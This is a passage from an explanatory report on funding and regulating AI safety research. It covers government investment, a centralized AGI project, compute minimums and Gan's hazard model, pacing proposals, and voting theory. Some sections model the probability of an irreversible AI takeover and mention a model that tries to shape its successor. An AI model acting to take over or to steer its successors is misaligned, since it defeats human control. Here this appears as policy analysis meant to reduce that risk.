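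Without advice like this, officials may go by whatever is easiest to see. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation that assumes governments and other funders respond to benchmark scores, adoption, press coverage and past incidents. If that assumption is roughly right, early-stage safety research would struggle to get noticed.

### How well governments pick

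The best evidence on how well a government picks AI investments concerns companies rather than safety research. China's national and local governments run venture funds, which buy stakes in young companies. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, compared these funds with private ones. They combined two commercial databases with China's company register and found 1,863 government funds. About three quarters of the money went into other funds first, so they traced it through up to four layers until it reached an operating business. Between 2000 and 2023, the money reached 9,623 AI companies.

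Private funds clustered in the rich coastal provinces, and many poorer provinces had almost none. The distribution of government funds matched that of AI companies much more closely. Government funds also backed companies with weaker records. At the time of investment, privately backed companies had produced three times more AI software than government-backed ones.

By the end of 2023, the companies the government chose had increased their software output by around 500 percent. This was faster growth than at the privately funded companies, which still produced more in total. Companies that start small can show high percentage growth from small absolute gains. A company that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500 percent but adds only 10 products, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by 400 percent and adds 24. The result is therefore good evidence that officials don't simply waste the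 money, but much weaker evidence that they pick companies better than private investors do.

Private investors seem to take the government's choices seriously. Among companies that received both government and private money, about 71 percent received the government's first. Private money was more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when the government's money had come through another fund, especially if the company had little track record. Investors may have taken the government's choice as a sign that the company was good or that it had connections in government, and Beraja and colleagues can't fully separate these explanations.

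They are also cautious about copying the model. Their data can't show whether the gains justified the cost or whether another policy would have done better, and they warn that giving officials so much discretion creates opportunities for corruption. Software counts also don't measure social benefit. Safety grants are even harder to evaluate. A venture fund eventually finds out whether private investors want to buy in and whether the company sells anything, but a safety programme gets no such feedback. If no catastrophe happens, it is hard to know whether the grants helped prevent one.

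### A single government-led project

Some people want the US government to replace competing labs with one project of its own. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make such a project safer without taking a position on whether it should exist. The government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential materials and services. If the project took enough of the country's compute, nobody else could train a frontier model, even though the labs would remain private companies. It is contentious whether the act would allow this without the approval of Congress or the courts.

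A single project would end the race between American labs, a main cause of weak safety spending in the models of competition discussed earlier. Its managers could move compute from capability research to safety research without worrying that a domestic rival would release something first. The project might also be more secure. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, a research organisation, that stopping a determined foreign state from stealing a model may be impossible without government help.

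But the country would then lose the parallel experiments that competition allows, and a project that chose badly would have no other domestic project to learn from. Hastings-Woodhouse would reduce this problem by giving each line of safety research its own team. Concentration of power is harder to prevent through the project's design. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to prepare for crises that include "internal power grabs", and adds that a careless project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

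Under the proposed safeguards, technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, each time they scaled up compute by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. At formal checkpoints, work would stop until the team had made a case that continuing was safe. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model. Much would depend on this board, a small deliberative body inside a state programme, because the government would be both developer and regulator.

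### Lobbying, rivalry and slow budgets

A board like that would need to withstand pressure, and CAISI's recent history isn't encouraging. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill, advanced by a House committee in June, that would establish the office in law and authorise its funding. This would presumably make it harder for an administration to reshape the office at will.

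Lobbying distorts public spending because each winner has more at stake than each loser. A $1 billion subsidy shared by five labs is worth $200 million to each of them and costs each American about $3, so the labs will hire lobbyists to get it and hardly any taxpayers will oppose it. The people who would benefit from safety research are as scattered as taxpayers. Narrower interests can do well. NIST's 2026 budget includes $663 million for one-off projects that Congress specified, according to House Science Committee figures. That is more than a third of NIST's total and about 66 times what CAISI received. Some of those projects may be excellent, but nobody had to show that they were worth more than testing frontier models.

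Countries can race each other as labs do. The US and China can take the place of the two labs in the earlier game, but no court can change both governments' payoffs by making them pay for damage. Budget documents also reflect this rivalry. The National Science and Technology Council lists "U.S. global dominance in AI" as an aim of federal research, and the planned expansion of CAISI had a similar purpose alongside its testing work.

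Public budgets are also slow. The administration published its 2027 request in April 2026, for a fiscal year that ends in September 2027. Over those 17 months, a compute bill growing fourfold a year, as Anthropic's has been, would rise about sevenfold. Congress must then approve the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five spending bills for fiscal 2027 on 12 November, six weeks after the year had begun. Even approved money can take months to arrive. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's fiscal 2026 spending plan in June 2026, more than eight months into the fiscal year, and had already begun work on the 2028 budget.

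A long programme on secure hardware can withstand a late budget better than a plan to rent chips next month. Governments can also act quickly when they prepare. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a US system, set up in 1959, that within a year cut the time urgent intelligence warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Moving information is easier than moving money, but a safety fund with authority to spend before the next budget could avoid much of the budget delay.

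### Taxes and votes

Taxation is the state's best answer to free riding. In the earlier example of three labs, a government could charge each a third of the cost of the research, and none could refuse to pay. The government would still have to work out how much research to buy, without relying on what the labs said it was worth to them.

Free riding also recurs between countries. If British taxpayers fund a better test for deception and the researchers publish it, labs in California and Hangzhou can use it for free. A government could keep the results secret, but then fewer labs would become safer. CAISI's decision to stop publishing has this drawback, whatever the reason for it, because other people can't use work that American taxpayers have already paid for.

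Voters can remove a government that neglects safety, but not the board of an AI lab. Elections are a blunt way to control an AI budget, however, because each vote also covers taxes, health care and everything else. A minister can open a new supercomputer before an election, while the only result of a good safety programme may be that an accident didn't happen. Accountability to voters is no defence of state allocation in China, where citizens can't vote out the national government that runs some of the largest funds. American elections also exclude the billions of people abroad who would share the harm if an American project went badly wrong.

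## State rules on private compute: minimum shares for safety research

A government that can't fund enough safety research itself could require each frontier lab to use at least a certain share of its own compute for it. The rule could take effect without a new public budget, and no lab it covered could leave the research to the others.

### Pledges and the Pacing the Frontier letter

Labs have so far made such commitments only voluntarily. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent applied only to the compute it had secured by then. If its compute has since grown about threefold a year, as its spending has, the pledged amount would be less than 1 percent of the total three years later. In May 2024, ten months after the announcement, OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to use the compute, and Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised share. In 2024 a group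 led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes, but the request was not binding.

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP divides the letter into three claims: that labs are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to pace is a good response. IFP finds some empirical support for the first claim and mostly qualitative arguments for the other two. The request was general enough to cover many policies, so others had to work out what a government should require.

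### Minimum shares for customers and published safety research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its proposal in August, about a week after the letter. The proposal would require each lab to use a minimum share of its compute, for example 70 percent, to serve outside customers, and another minimum share for safety research that the lab publishes. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent and later rise to perhaps 25 percent. At 70 and 25 percent, only 5 percent would remain for capability research. Most of the slowdown would come from the customer minimum, but that minimum would let labs earn money from chips they could no longer use for training.

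The safety minimum is harder to enforce because much research improves both safety and capability, and a lab knows far more than a regulator about which kind it is doing. The AI Futures Project therefore wants auditors to check whether the lab has published the work, rather than decide whether it counts as safety research. If a lab used its safety compute to find a cheaper way to train models, it would pay for all the chips, and its rivals could then use the method for free. Free riding, which usually discourages safety research, would in this case discourage capability research.

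This incentive is weaker than it looks, because the lab has to spend the compute on something. If a published training method is still worth $4 million to the lab and a published safety result is worth $1 million, the lab may choose the training method. That is a good reason to start at 5 percent. The AI Futures Project chose this share because it would do little harm even if labs spent all of it on capability research.

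Requiring labs to publish too much would also make the safety research less useful, because a lab won't run experiments on its best models if it then has to reveal how they work. The proposal would therefore let labs withhold some code, such as any that reveals a model's architecture, and let safety researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure the lab published any capability progress. The minimum would rise only once the arrangement was producing safety progress without too much capability progress.

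### A cap on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project ultimately wants to limit risk, and compute shares are only a rough proxy for it. If a government could run the system well, the project would prefer to cap the risk each lab creates, for example at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk of a lab's plans for the coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

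The 1 percent figure comes from an example with three labs, in which AI takes 18 months to get from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. At full speed the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent, and the cap is meant to reduce it to about 40 percent. Three labs that each run a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months create a combined risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 percent. If pacing stretched the period to 30 months at the same monthly risk, the combined risk would be about 60 percent. A monthly cap therefore has to get stricter as the period gets longer, or the government also has to cap the total risk.

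The AI Futures Project admits that a 1 percent risk per month is enormously high. It is about 14,000 times the rate of catastrophic failure that US aviation rules allow, which is one in a billion per flight hour.

Unlike fixed compute shares, a risk cap would reward anything that reduces danger, such as withdrawing a model that tries to shape its successor, or using a safer but less efficient design. Most of the extra time that fixed shares provide also comes while models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time later, when models are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research.

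However, a risk cap depends on the kind of judgement that the publication rule is designed to avoid. Labs would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use a high estimate to punish a lab it disliked. Either bias would be hard to prove. With compute shares, every lab has to meet the same percentages, so favouritism is easier to spot. A monthly cap also gives labs little reason to do safety research that will produce results only years later.

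### Danger thresholds and waiting periods

IFP's version of pacing also moves resources, but only away from activities that cross a danger threshold, and it uses incentives rather than fixed minimums. Capability research might still go much faster than it does today. IFP wants early policies to do little harm if the risks turn out to be small, to avoid putting cautious labs at a disadvantage, and to avoid creating a regulator that is easy to misuse. A 5 percent trial would probably meet the first condition, but a 70 percent customer minimum might not. IFP leaves open whether the government should influence where the freed resources go.

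Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for using the time gained from pacing on safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, estimated that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if labs used it to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five parts:

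- Labs would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block dangerous training or releases.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with access similar to an employee's.
- Labs would wait before using a much more capable model to improve future models.
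- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the wait would last 60 to 90 days, and the last part would block models whose safety and security hadn't kept up with their capabilities. The outline sets no compute shares, but the wait would still affect allocation because a lab could use its best model for safety research during that time, but not for capability research.

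Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model from November to January. Parekh adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff into alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens it had already moved. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, and thinks voluntary action can't be enough because one company that defects could put the public at risk.

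In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. A rule that slows every lab equally might also protect the leader's position. This is a good reason not to let the leading lab write the rules, though it doesn't show that pacing is wrong.

### Gan's model of a lab's compute

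Neither the AI Futures Project nor Amodei calculates how much safety research is worth what customers or capability research would have to give up. Gan's November 2026 model does, for a single lab under a regulator. The lab divides its compute into shares:

x + s + i = 1,

where x goes to capability research, s to safety research and i to customers. At "full speed" the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. Capability, F, rises from 0, when AI can automate coding, to 1, when it outperforms top experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, which Gan calls the takeoff period. The pace of research is

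dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months. φ(F) is the speedup from AI's help with its own development, which makes research ten times faster by the end for the same compute. Gan sets ε at 1/2, so halving the research share slows research by only about 29 percent. A lab that halved its research share throughout would finish in month 22.1, about four months late.

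Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ × [½ + ½√(s/0.05)].

When the lab is learning at full speed, half of its learning needs no dedicated compute, because it also learns in other ways, such as by studying the models it has already released. The other half depends on dedicated compute and has diminishing returns, so raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent speeds up learning by only about 62 percent. The constant σ is about 0.086 per month.

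The hazard, or the chance per month of a catastrophe that hasn't yet happened, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The h term is the risk from each month spent at a given capability level, and the k term is the risk from each step up. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both. By the end of the takeoff period at full speed, S is about 1.55, which cuts the hazard to about a fifth of what it would be otherwise. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Slowing down is not necessarily safer in this model, because it gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also exposes the lab to the risk at each level for more months.

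The pace equation also gives a rough estimate of the effect of the AI Futures Project's minimums. If capability research got a constant 5 percent of compute, the lab would finish in about month 33, or 15 months late. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would. On that assumption, the delay would be about 10 months.

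### Whether customers or capability research should pay

Gan's regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe under two limits. Customers can lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. No level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the lab.

If all the extra safety compute comes from customers' share and the shares stay constant, the lab can put up to 14.8 percent of its compute into safety. Customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent. They get about 22 percent less compute but only 11.5 percent less service, because in the model the lab cuts the least valuable uses first.

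From there, taking the next unit of safety compute from capability research reduces hazard by 25 percent more than taking it from customers, because it also gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But it delays better models and the end of the takeoff period, when research chips can be switched to serving customers. The loss from delaying the end of takeoff depends on how much of the freed compute customers can use.

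| Customers' share after the takeoff period | Hazard cut per unit of service lost if customers pay | Hazard cut per unit of service lost if research pays | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

Taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research are equally good when customers would get 63.5 percent of the compute after the takeoff period. Above that threshold, customers lose so much from a late finish that it is better to take some compute from them now. Below it, they lose less from the delay, so capability research should give up some compute too.

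If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of the compute, the share for safety research should come from it, however much compute customers could use later, because each percentage point taken from capability research then causes less delay. Gan thinks Anthropic's figure of at least 73 percent for early 2026 points towards taking the compute from capability research, although the true research share could be lower. The threshold depends on how quickly extra compute loses value to customers. It falls to 42.9 percent if the value falls more slowly than Gan assumes, and rises above 100 percent if the value falls much faster. Gan describes the assumed rate as a choice about how to value services, not an estimate.

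### Why early safety research protects more

The timing of a lab's safety research matters more than whether its compute comes from customer services or capability research, at least when lost services are limited to 11.5 percent. Customers lose the same amount of service under all three safety plans in this table, and capability research keeps 50 percent of the compute.

| Plan | Safety share | Probability of catastrophe |
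|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% halfway | 51.0% |

Safety research reduces the hazard more when it is done early, because knowledge gained in the first month applies in every later month, and by the last month almost no time remains for new knowledge to help. Early safety research also takes less from customers, because the lab has less compute then and its models are less useful. Allowing cuts to capability research as well improves the twelve-stage result by less than one percentage point, even when customers can't use the freed compute.

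The fall from 75 to 51 percent depends on assumed risks and is not a forecast. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project's example, and Gan set σ so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce it to 40 percent. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead, and the effect of the pause is scaled to match, the twelve-stage plan reduces it to 14 percent. Both results depend on the assumption that safety research is fairly productive. If it were a tenth as productive, slowing capability research would increase the hazard, because the extra months of exposure would outweigh the extra learning.

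For the early surge, Gan assumes that a regulator can see every use of compute and enforce the shares perfectly from the first day. The AI Futures Project's plan starts at only 5 percent, rising later to 25, because nobody has tested the publication rules. A government could reconcile the two approaches by testing a small minimum now and having a large one ready for when AI can automate coding.

### Enforcing the minimums

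Mistaking capability research for safety research can make a minimum share less effective. Gan tested constant shares that a regulator had to set before knowing how safety research would work. When safety research didn't also advance capability, the best constant share came within 0.15 percentage points of what an informed regulator could achieve at the baseline limit on lost services. When it did, the gap was 7 to 11 percentage points across the variants tested. The publication rule reduces the incentive to disguise capability research as safety research, but it doesn't stop honest safety research from advancing capability.

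A lab could also disguise capability research as serving customers. For example, an outside company could pay to run the lab's model, use it to generate training data and sell the data back to the lab. The AI Futures Project proposes banning labs from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and having auditors check that they comply.

A California bill, SB 27, shows how hard such details are to write into law. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, as reported in Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. From April 2027 it would limit the share of compute that the largest developers could use for frontier research, and from July a state office could set a minimum share for safety. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill, and they advised one of its co-sponsors, but they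 still found several ways around it:

- Labs could do their research with smaller models that the bill exempts.
- Startups could do research with a lab's models without it counting towards the lab's limit, and the results might find their way back.
- Each developer could choose how to measure its computing operations, which would help those with a wider mix of chips.
- Independent checks of the compute reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the limit took effect.

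Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of annual revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves the percentage blank. Anthropic spends more than $100 million a day on compute, so it might treat a $1 million fine as an ordinary expense. The percentage could therefore be one of the most important terms in the bill.

Even with perfect enforcement, the same percentages would affect labs differently. A lab that already uses most of its compute to serve customers could easily meet a 70 percent minimum for that use, while one that relies on research to catch up would have to change its whole plan. If customers didn't want that much service at a profitable price, the second lab would have to sell it at a loss or leave chips idle. Compute minimums also don't control who does the work, so a lab could meet the safety minimum with routine experiments and keep its best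 researchers on capability.

### Foreign rivals

US rules can't bind labs in China. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at about four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US labs stopped, because Chinese labs learn so much from American models and methods. Slowing US labs would therefore slow Chinese labs too. Better security might even increase the lead, since others may steal the models of a lab that races ahead with poor security.

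This gives the US some time, but not much. Gan's best plans for the two cases in the first table delay each capability by at most 5.5 months, but the pace equation suggests that the AI Futures Project's full minimums would cause a delay of 10 to 15 months. The longer delay could use up the whole lead, which is presumably why the AI Futures Project would let the US speed up again if China were about to overtake it. Amodei would combine domestic limits with stronger export controls on chips, limits on China's remote access to data centres, and better protection of models.

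### How much service to give up

Gan's model can find the safest plan for a given loss of services, but it can't determine how much loss is acceptable. The 11.5 percent limit is a policy setting, and two larger limits Gan tests give very different results. These are the probabilities of catastrophe under the best twelve-stage plans, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

| Services customers lose | Only customers pay | Research can also pay, and customers can use the freed compute | Research can also pay, but customers can't use the freed compute |
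|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

If the compute for safety research comes only from customer services, giving up the first 11.5 percent of those services reduces the risk by 24 percentage points. Giving up the next 23 percent reduces it by another 15 points, and the 35 percent after that by only 6. Whoever sets the minimum share has to decide where to stop by weighing medical research, cheaper software and AI's other benefits against the chance of a catastrophe.

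Under SB 27, the government would decide how the limits change over time, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB*, which endorses the bill. Officials can measure compute and hire experts to estimate risk, but they can't learn from either how much service the public would give up for more safety. They could ask a citizens' assembly or choose a number themselves. Customers would probably choose a lower number than people who rarely use AI, because those people would share the benefit of lower risk but lose little of the service.

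## What economic theory says discussion can add to a group decision

The members of an assembly deciding how much service to give up for safety would know different things and want different outcomes. Economists have good reasons to expect discussion to help when people hold different evidence, but the case for it is weaker and depends more on the voting rule when people want different outcomes.

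### Majorities and shared mistakes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a proof that a majority can be more reliable than any of its members. Suppose a panel of n people, where n is odd, votes on a question with a right answer, such as whether a safety method works. Each member is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is

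P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k members are right. If 11 members are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time. But if each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 25 percent of the time, and adding more members makes it worse.

The weak point in Condorcet's reasoning is the assumption that members' judgments are independent. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) points out that members who have never met can make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence, methods or concepts. Suppose the whole panel relies on one set of published test results, which are sound four times in five. Each member is right 70 percent of the time when the results are sound, but only 20 percent of the time when they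 are misleading. Each member is then right 60 percent of the time overall, but large panels do much worse than Condorcet's formula implies.

| Panel size | Majority right, independent members | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

No panel of any size can get above 80 percent here, because almost everyone goes wrong together when the test results are misleading. Something similar happened when researchers asked an audience of about 5,000 people how many Roman emperors there were. The average guess was 19.5 and the answer was 134, Stafford reports in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*. Stafford thinks people relied on their memory of the famous emperors. The same audience did well on the height of the Eiffel Tower, guessing 344 metres on average when the true height was 324.

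### Pooling evidence

Discussion can help because a vote makes poor use of what the voters know. *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2024) models each piece of evidence as a number, positive if it supports one option and negative if it supports the other. Each person adds up their evidence and votes for the option the total supports.

Suppose three advisers are deciding whether to fund a research project. All of them have read a favourable paper, worth +2, and one also knows that another team failed to reproduce the result, which is worth −5. Without discussion they vote two to one for the project, although their combined evidence adds up to −3. If the adviser who knows about the failed attempt mentions it before the vote, all three reject the project. Voting without discussion counted the paper three times and gave the best-informed adviser no extra weight.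 Discussion can also combine facts that are useless separately, for example if one adviser knows which chips a project needs and another knows that the team can't get them.

However, discussion can also make a good decision worse. Suppose one adviser knows of a benchmark score worth +2, which is easy to explain, and each of the other two has a different practical worry worth −1.5, which is hard to put into words. Without discussion they vote two to one against the project, which is the right decision because the values total −1. If they discuss it and only the benchmark score is communicated, each doubter's estimate rises to +0.5 and the vote becomes unanimous in favour. Hayek's tacit knowledge is especially easy to lose this way.

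Dietrich and Spiekermann find four situations in which discussion does harm, always by giving some evidence too much influence:

- Members start with entirely separate evidence.
- They are very bad at sharing evidence but very good at absorbing it.
- Some evidence is much easier to share than the rest.
- Some evidence is much easier to absorb than the rest.

They recommend discussions in which people share a lot and no type of evidence has an advantage, though some people may reasonably have more influence than others.

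Pooling information can't supply evidence that nobody has. In one example with five noisy sources, a person who had all five would be right about 87 percent of the time, and no amount of discussion among any number of people can improve on that. Nobody has a good measurement of how much harder safety gets as AI models become more capable, so a panel can't find out by sharing what its members know. It might still discover that its confident members have no better evidence than anyone else.

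The experiment with the emperors also tested discussion. KRCU Public Radio (2018) reports that errors fell when small groups discussed some of the questions. Groups most often reported that they had "shared arguments and reasoned together", rather than giving way to their most stubborn member. This result is encouraging, but the questions were all general knowledge, and somebody in the audience might have known the answers.

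### A voting cycle over an AI budget

People who agree on all the facts may still want different things. Suppose three parties of equal size must choose what share of a public AI budget goes to safety research.

| Party | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth Party | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Centre Party | 15% | 25% | 5% |
| Safety Party | 25% | 5% | 15% |

The Safety Party thinks a half-funded programme would only create false confidence, so it prefers 5 percent to 15. In pairwise votes, the Growth and Safety parties choose 5 percent over 15, the Growth and Centre parties choose 15 over 25, and the Centre and Safety parties choose 25 over 5. Every option therefore loses a majority vote to another.

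This gives whoever sets the order of votes power over the result. If parliament votes on two options and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the option left until last always wins. Scoring the options doesn't help either, because with two points for a first choice and one for a second, all three tie at three points.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. When there are at least three options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

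- It produces a consistent ranking, without cycles, for any combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed separately in the 1970s that voters will also sometimes have a reason to misreport their preferences. Their theorem covers any voting rule that picks a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and no one person always decides, then in some situation somebody does better by voting insincerely. Suppose parliament votes on 5 against 15 percent, and then on the winner against 25. If everyone votes sincerely, 5 wins the first vote and 25 wins the second, which is the Growth Party's worst result. If the Growth Party instead votes for 15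 over its favourite, 5, in the first round, 15 wins both votes and the party gets its second choice.

### Putting the options on one line

Both theorems allow for every possible combination of preferences, and discussion might rule some of them out. In *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, Dryzek and List (2003) argue that discussion can promote conditions under which the theorems no longer apply. One such condition is that preferences are single-peaked. This means that people see the options as lying along a single line, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction.

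In the budget example, the Growth and Centre parties already have single-peaked preferences on a line from 5 to 25 percent. Suppose discussion convinces the Safety Party that 15 percent would do some good, so it now ranks 25 first, 15 second and 5 last. Then 15 percent beats both alternatives by two to one and the cycle disappears, although no party has changed its first choice. When everyone's preferences are single-peaked, every other option loses to the favourite of the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other. If the group adopts the median of everyone's stated favourites, nobody can gain by lying about theirs.

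In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested whether real discussions have this effect. They used nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas and whether Australia should become a republic. In a deliberative poll, organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and invite them to spend a weekend discussing the issue. Participants talk in small groups with neutral moderators and question experts who disagree with one another, then answer the interview questions again.

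For each issue, List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted the same line. This share rose by 10.1 percentage points on average, but the effect depended on how much public attention the issue had already received.

| Earlier public attention | Number of issues | Average change in share |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | 3 | +0.116 |
| High | 3 | −0.006 |

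The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on how towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue. The four options had a natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. Half of the participants discussed tax sharing before they discussed the local airport, and half discussed it afterwards. In each half, most or all of the rise came while the group was discussing tax sharing, which is good evidence that the discussion caused it.

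Participants didn't generally come to agree about what to do. Agreement on first choices rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. Participants may have been copying the views of politicians they liked, but the results suggest that learning mattered too. Where List and colleagues could measure knowledge, the share rose by 0.147 on average among the participants who knew more at the end, and by 0.052 among the others.

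The polls are weaker evidence that discussion prevents voting cycles. Discussion made cycles less likely in principle, but all 13 issues already had an option that could beat or tie every other before anyone talked. The share of compute that should go to safety is probably a good subject for this kind of discussion, since the options have an obvious order from low to high and few people have thought about them. Whether AI threatens humanity has had far more attention, so discussion might do less to organise people's views on it.

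### Why people may hide what they know

Pooling evidence works only if people report it honestly. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) shows how the voting rule can affect whether they do. Its example is a jury, but the argument applies equally well to a three-member board deciding whether to allow a large training run.

Each member privately sees one piece of evidence, favourable or unfavourable, that is correct with probability p. Cautious members want to allow the run only if all three pieces are favourable, while bold members want to allow it if at least one is. Members don't know whether their colleagues are cautious or bold. They all report their evidence, which nobody else can check, and then vote.

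Suppose the board needs a unanimous vote to allow the run. A bold member with unfavourable evidence then risks nothing by claiming that it is favourable. If both colleagues have favourable evidence, the lie can persuade a cautious colleague and get the run approved, as the bold member wants. If both have unfavourable evidence, the bold member can still block the run by voting no.

Under majority rule, the lie could backfire. If both colleagues are bold and have unfavourable evidence, the lie persuades them to allow a run that all three would have rejected with full information. The liar can't stop it, because two votes are enough. Let q be the chance that a colleague is cautious. If a mistaken approval and a mistaken rejection are equally bad, honesty pays when

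(1 − q)² × [p³ + (1 − p)³] ≥ q² × p(1 − p).

The left side is the chance that the lie backfires, and the right side is the chance that it works. If colleagues are equally likely to be cautious or bold, honesty is always the better strategy. If 70 percent are cautious, honesty is better only when each piece of evidence is correct at least 86 percent of the time.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen also prove more generally that, under unanimity, everyone has a reason to be honest only if the members would always agree once they had the same evidence. Such a group could share information fully under any voting rule, so unanimity gives it no advantage. Asking members to declare their leanings in advance can also make them less honest, because uncertainty about their colleagues' leanings makes lying risky.

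*Deliberation with Evidence* (Mathis 2011) reverses both conclusions by assuming that members can prove what they know. Unanimity is then the only rule that always leads to full sharing of information, and uncertainty about preferences generally prevents full sharing. Presumably, under unanimity, a cautious member can refuse to approve the run until colleagues show their evidence. So a board whose members can produce test logs might do well with unanimity, while one that relies on private impressions has more reason to use majority rule.

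In practice, the voting rule may matter less than either model implies. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups with shared and conflicting interests. The rules led to clearly different outcomes without discussion, as theory predicted, but discussion significantly reduced the differences and improved efficiency throughout. This result may not extend to AI companies, because a company with billions of dollars invested in its next model has much more reason to lie than a volunteer in an experiment.

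### How many people should have to agree

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock consider how a person would choose a voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up. The person weighs external costs, which are the harm they expect from decisions that others make against their interests, against decision costs, which are the time and effort of reaching agreement. As a rule requires more people to agree, external costs fall and decision costs rise.

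Suppose that n members of a 100-person group must agree, external costs are 100/n and decision costs are n. The total is

100/n + n.

The total cost, n + 100/n, is lowest when its slope, 1 − 100/n², is zero, which gives n = 10 and a total cost of 20. Requiring 5 or 20 people to agree would raise the total to 25, and requiring only one person or all 100 would raise it to 101. More generally, if external costs are h/n and decision costs are cn, the best number is √(h/c), so the harm at stake, h, has to become four times as large to justify doubling the number who must agree.

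The best number for an AI decision therefore depends on how much harm the decision could do and how much would be lost by delaying it. The figures in this table are invented, but they show how much the best number can vary.

| Decision | External costs | Decision costs | Best number | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
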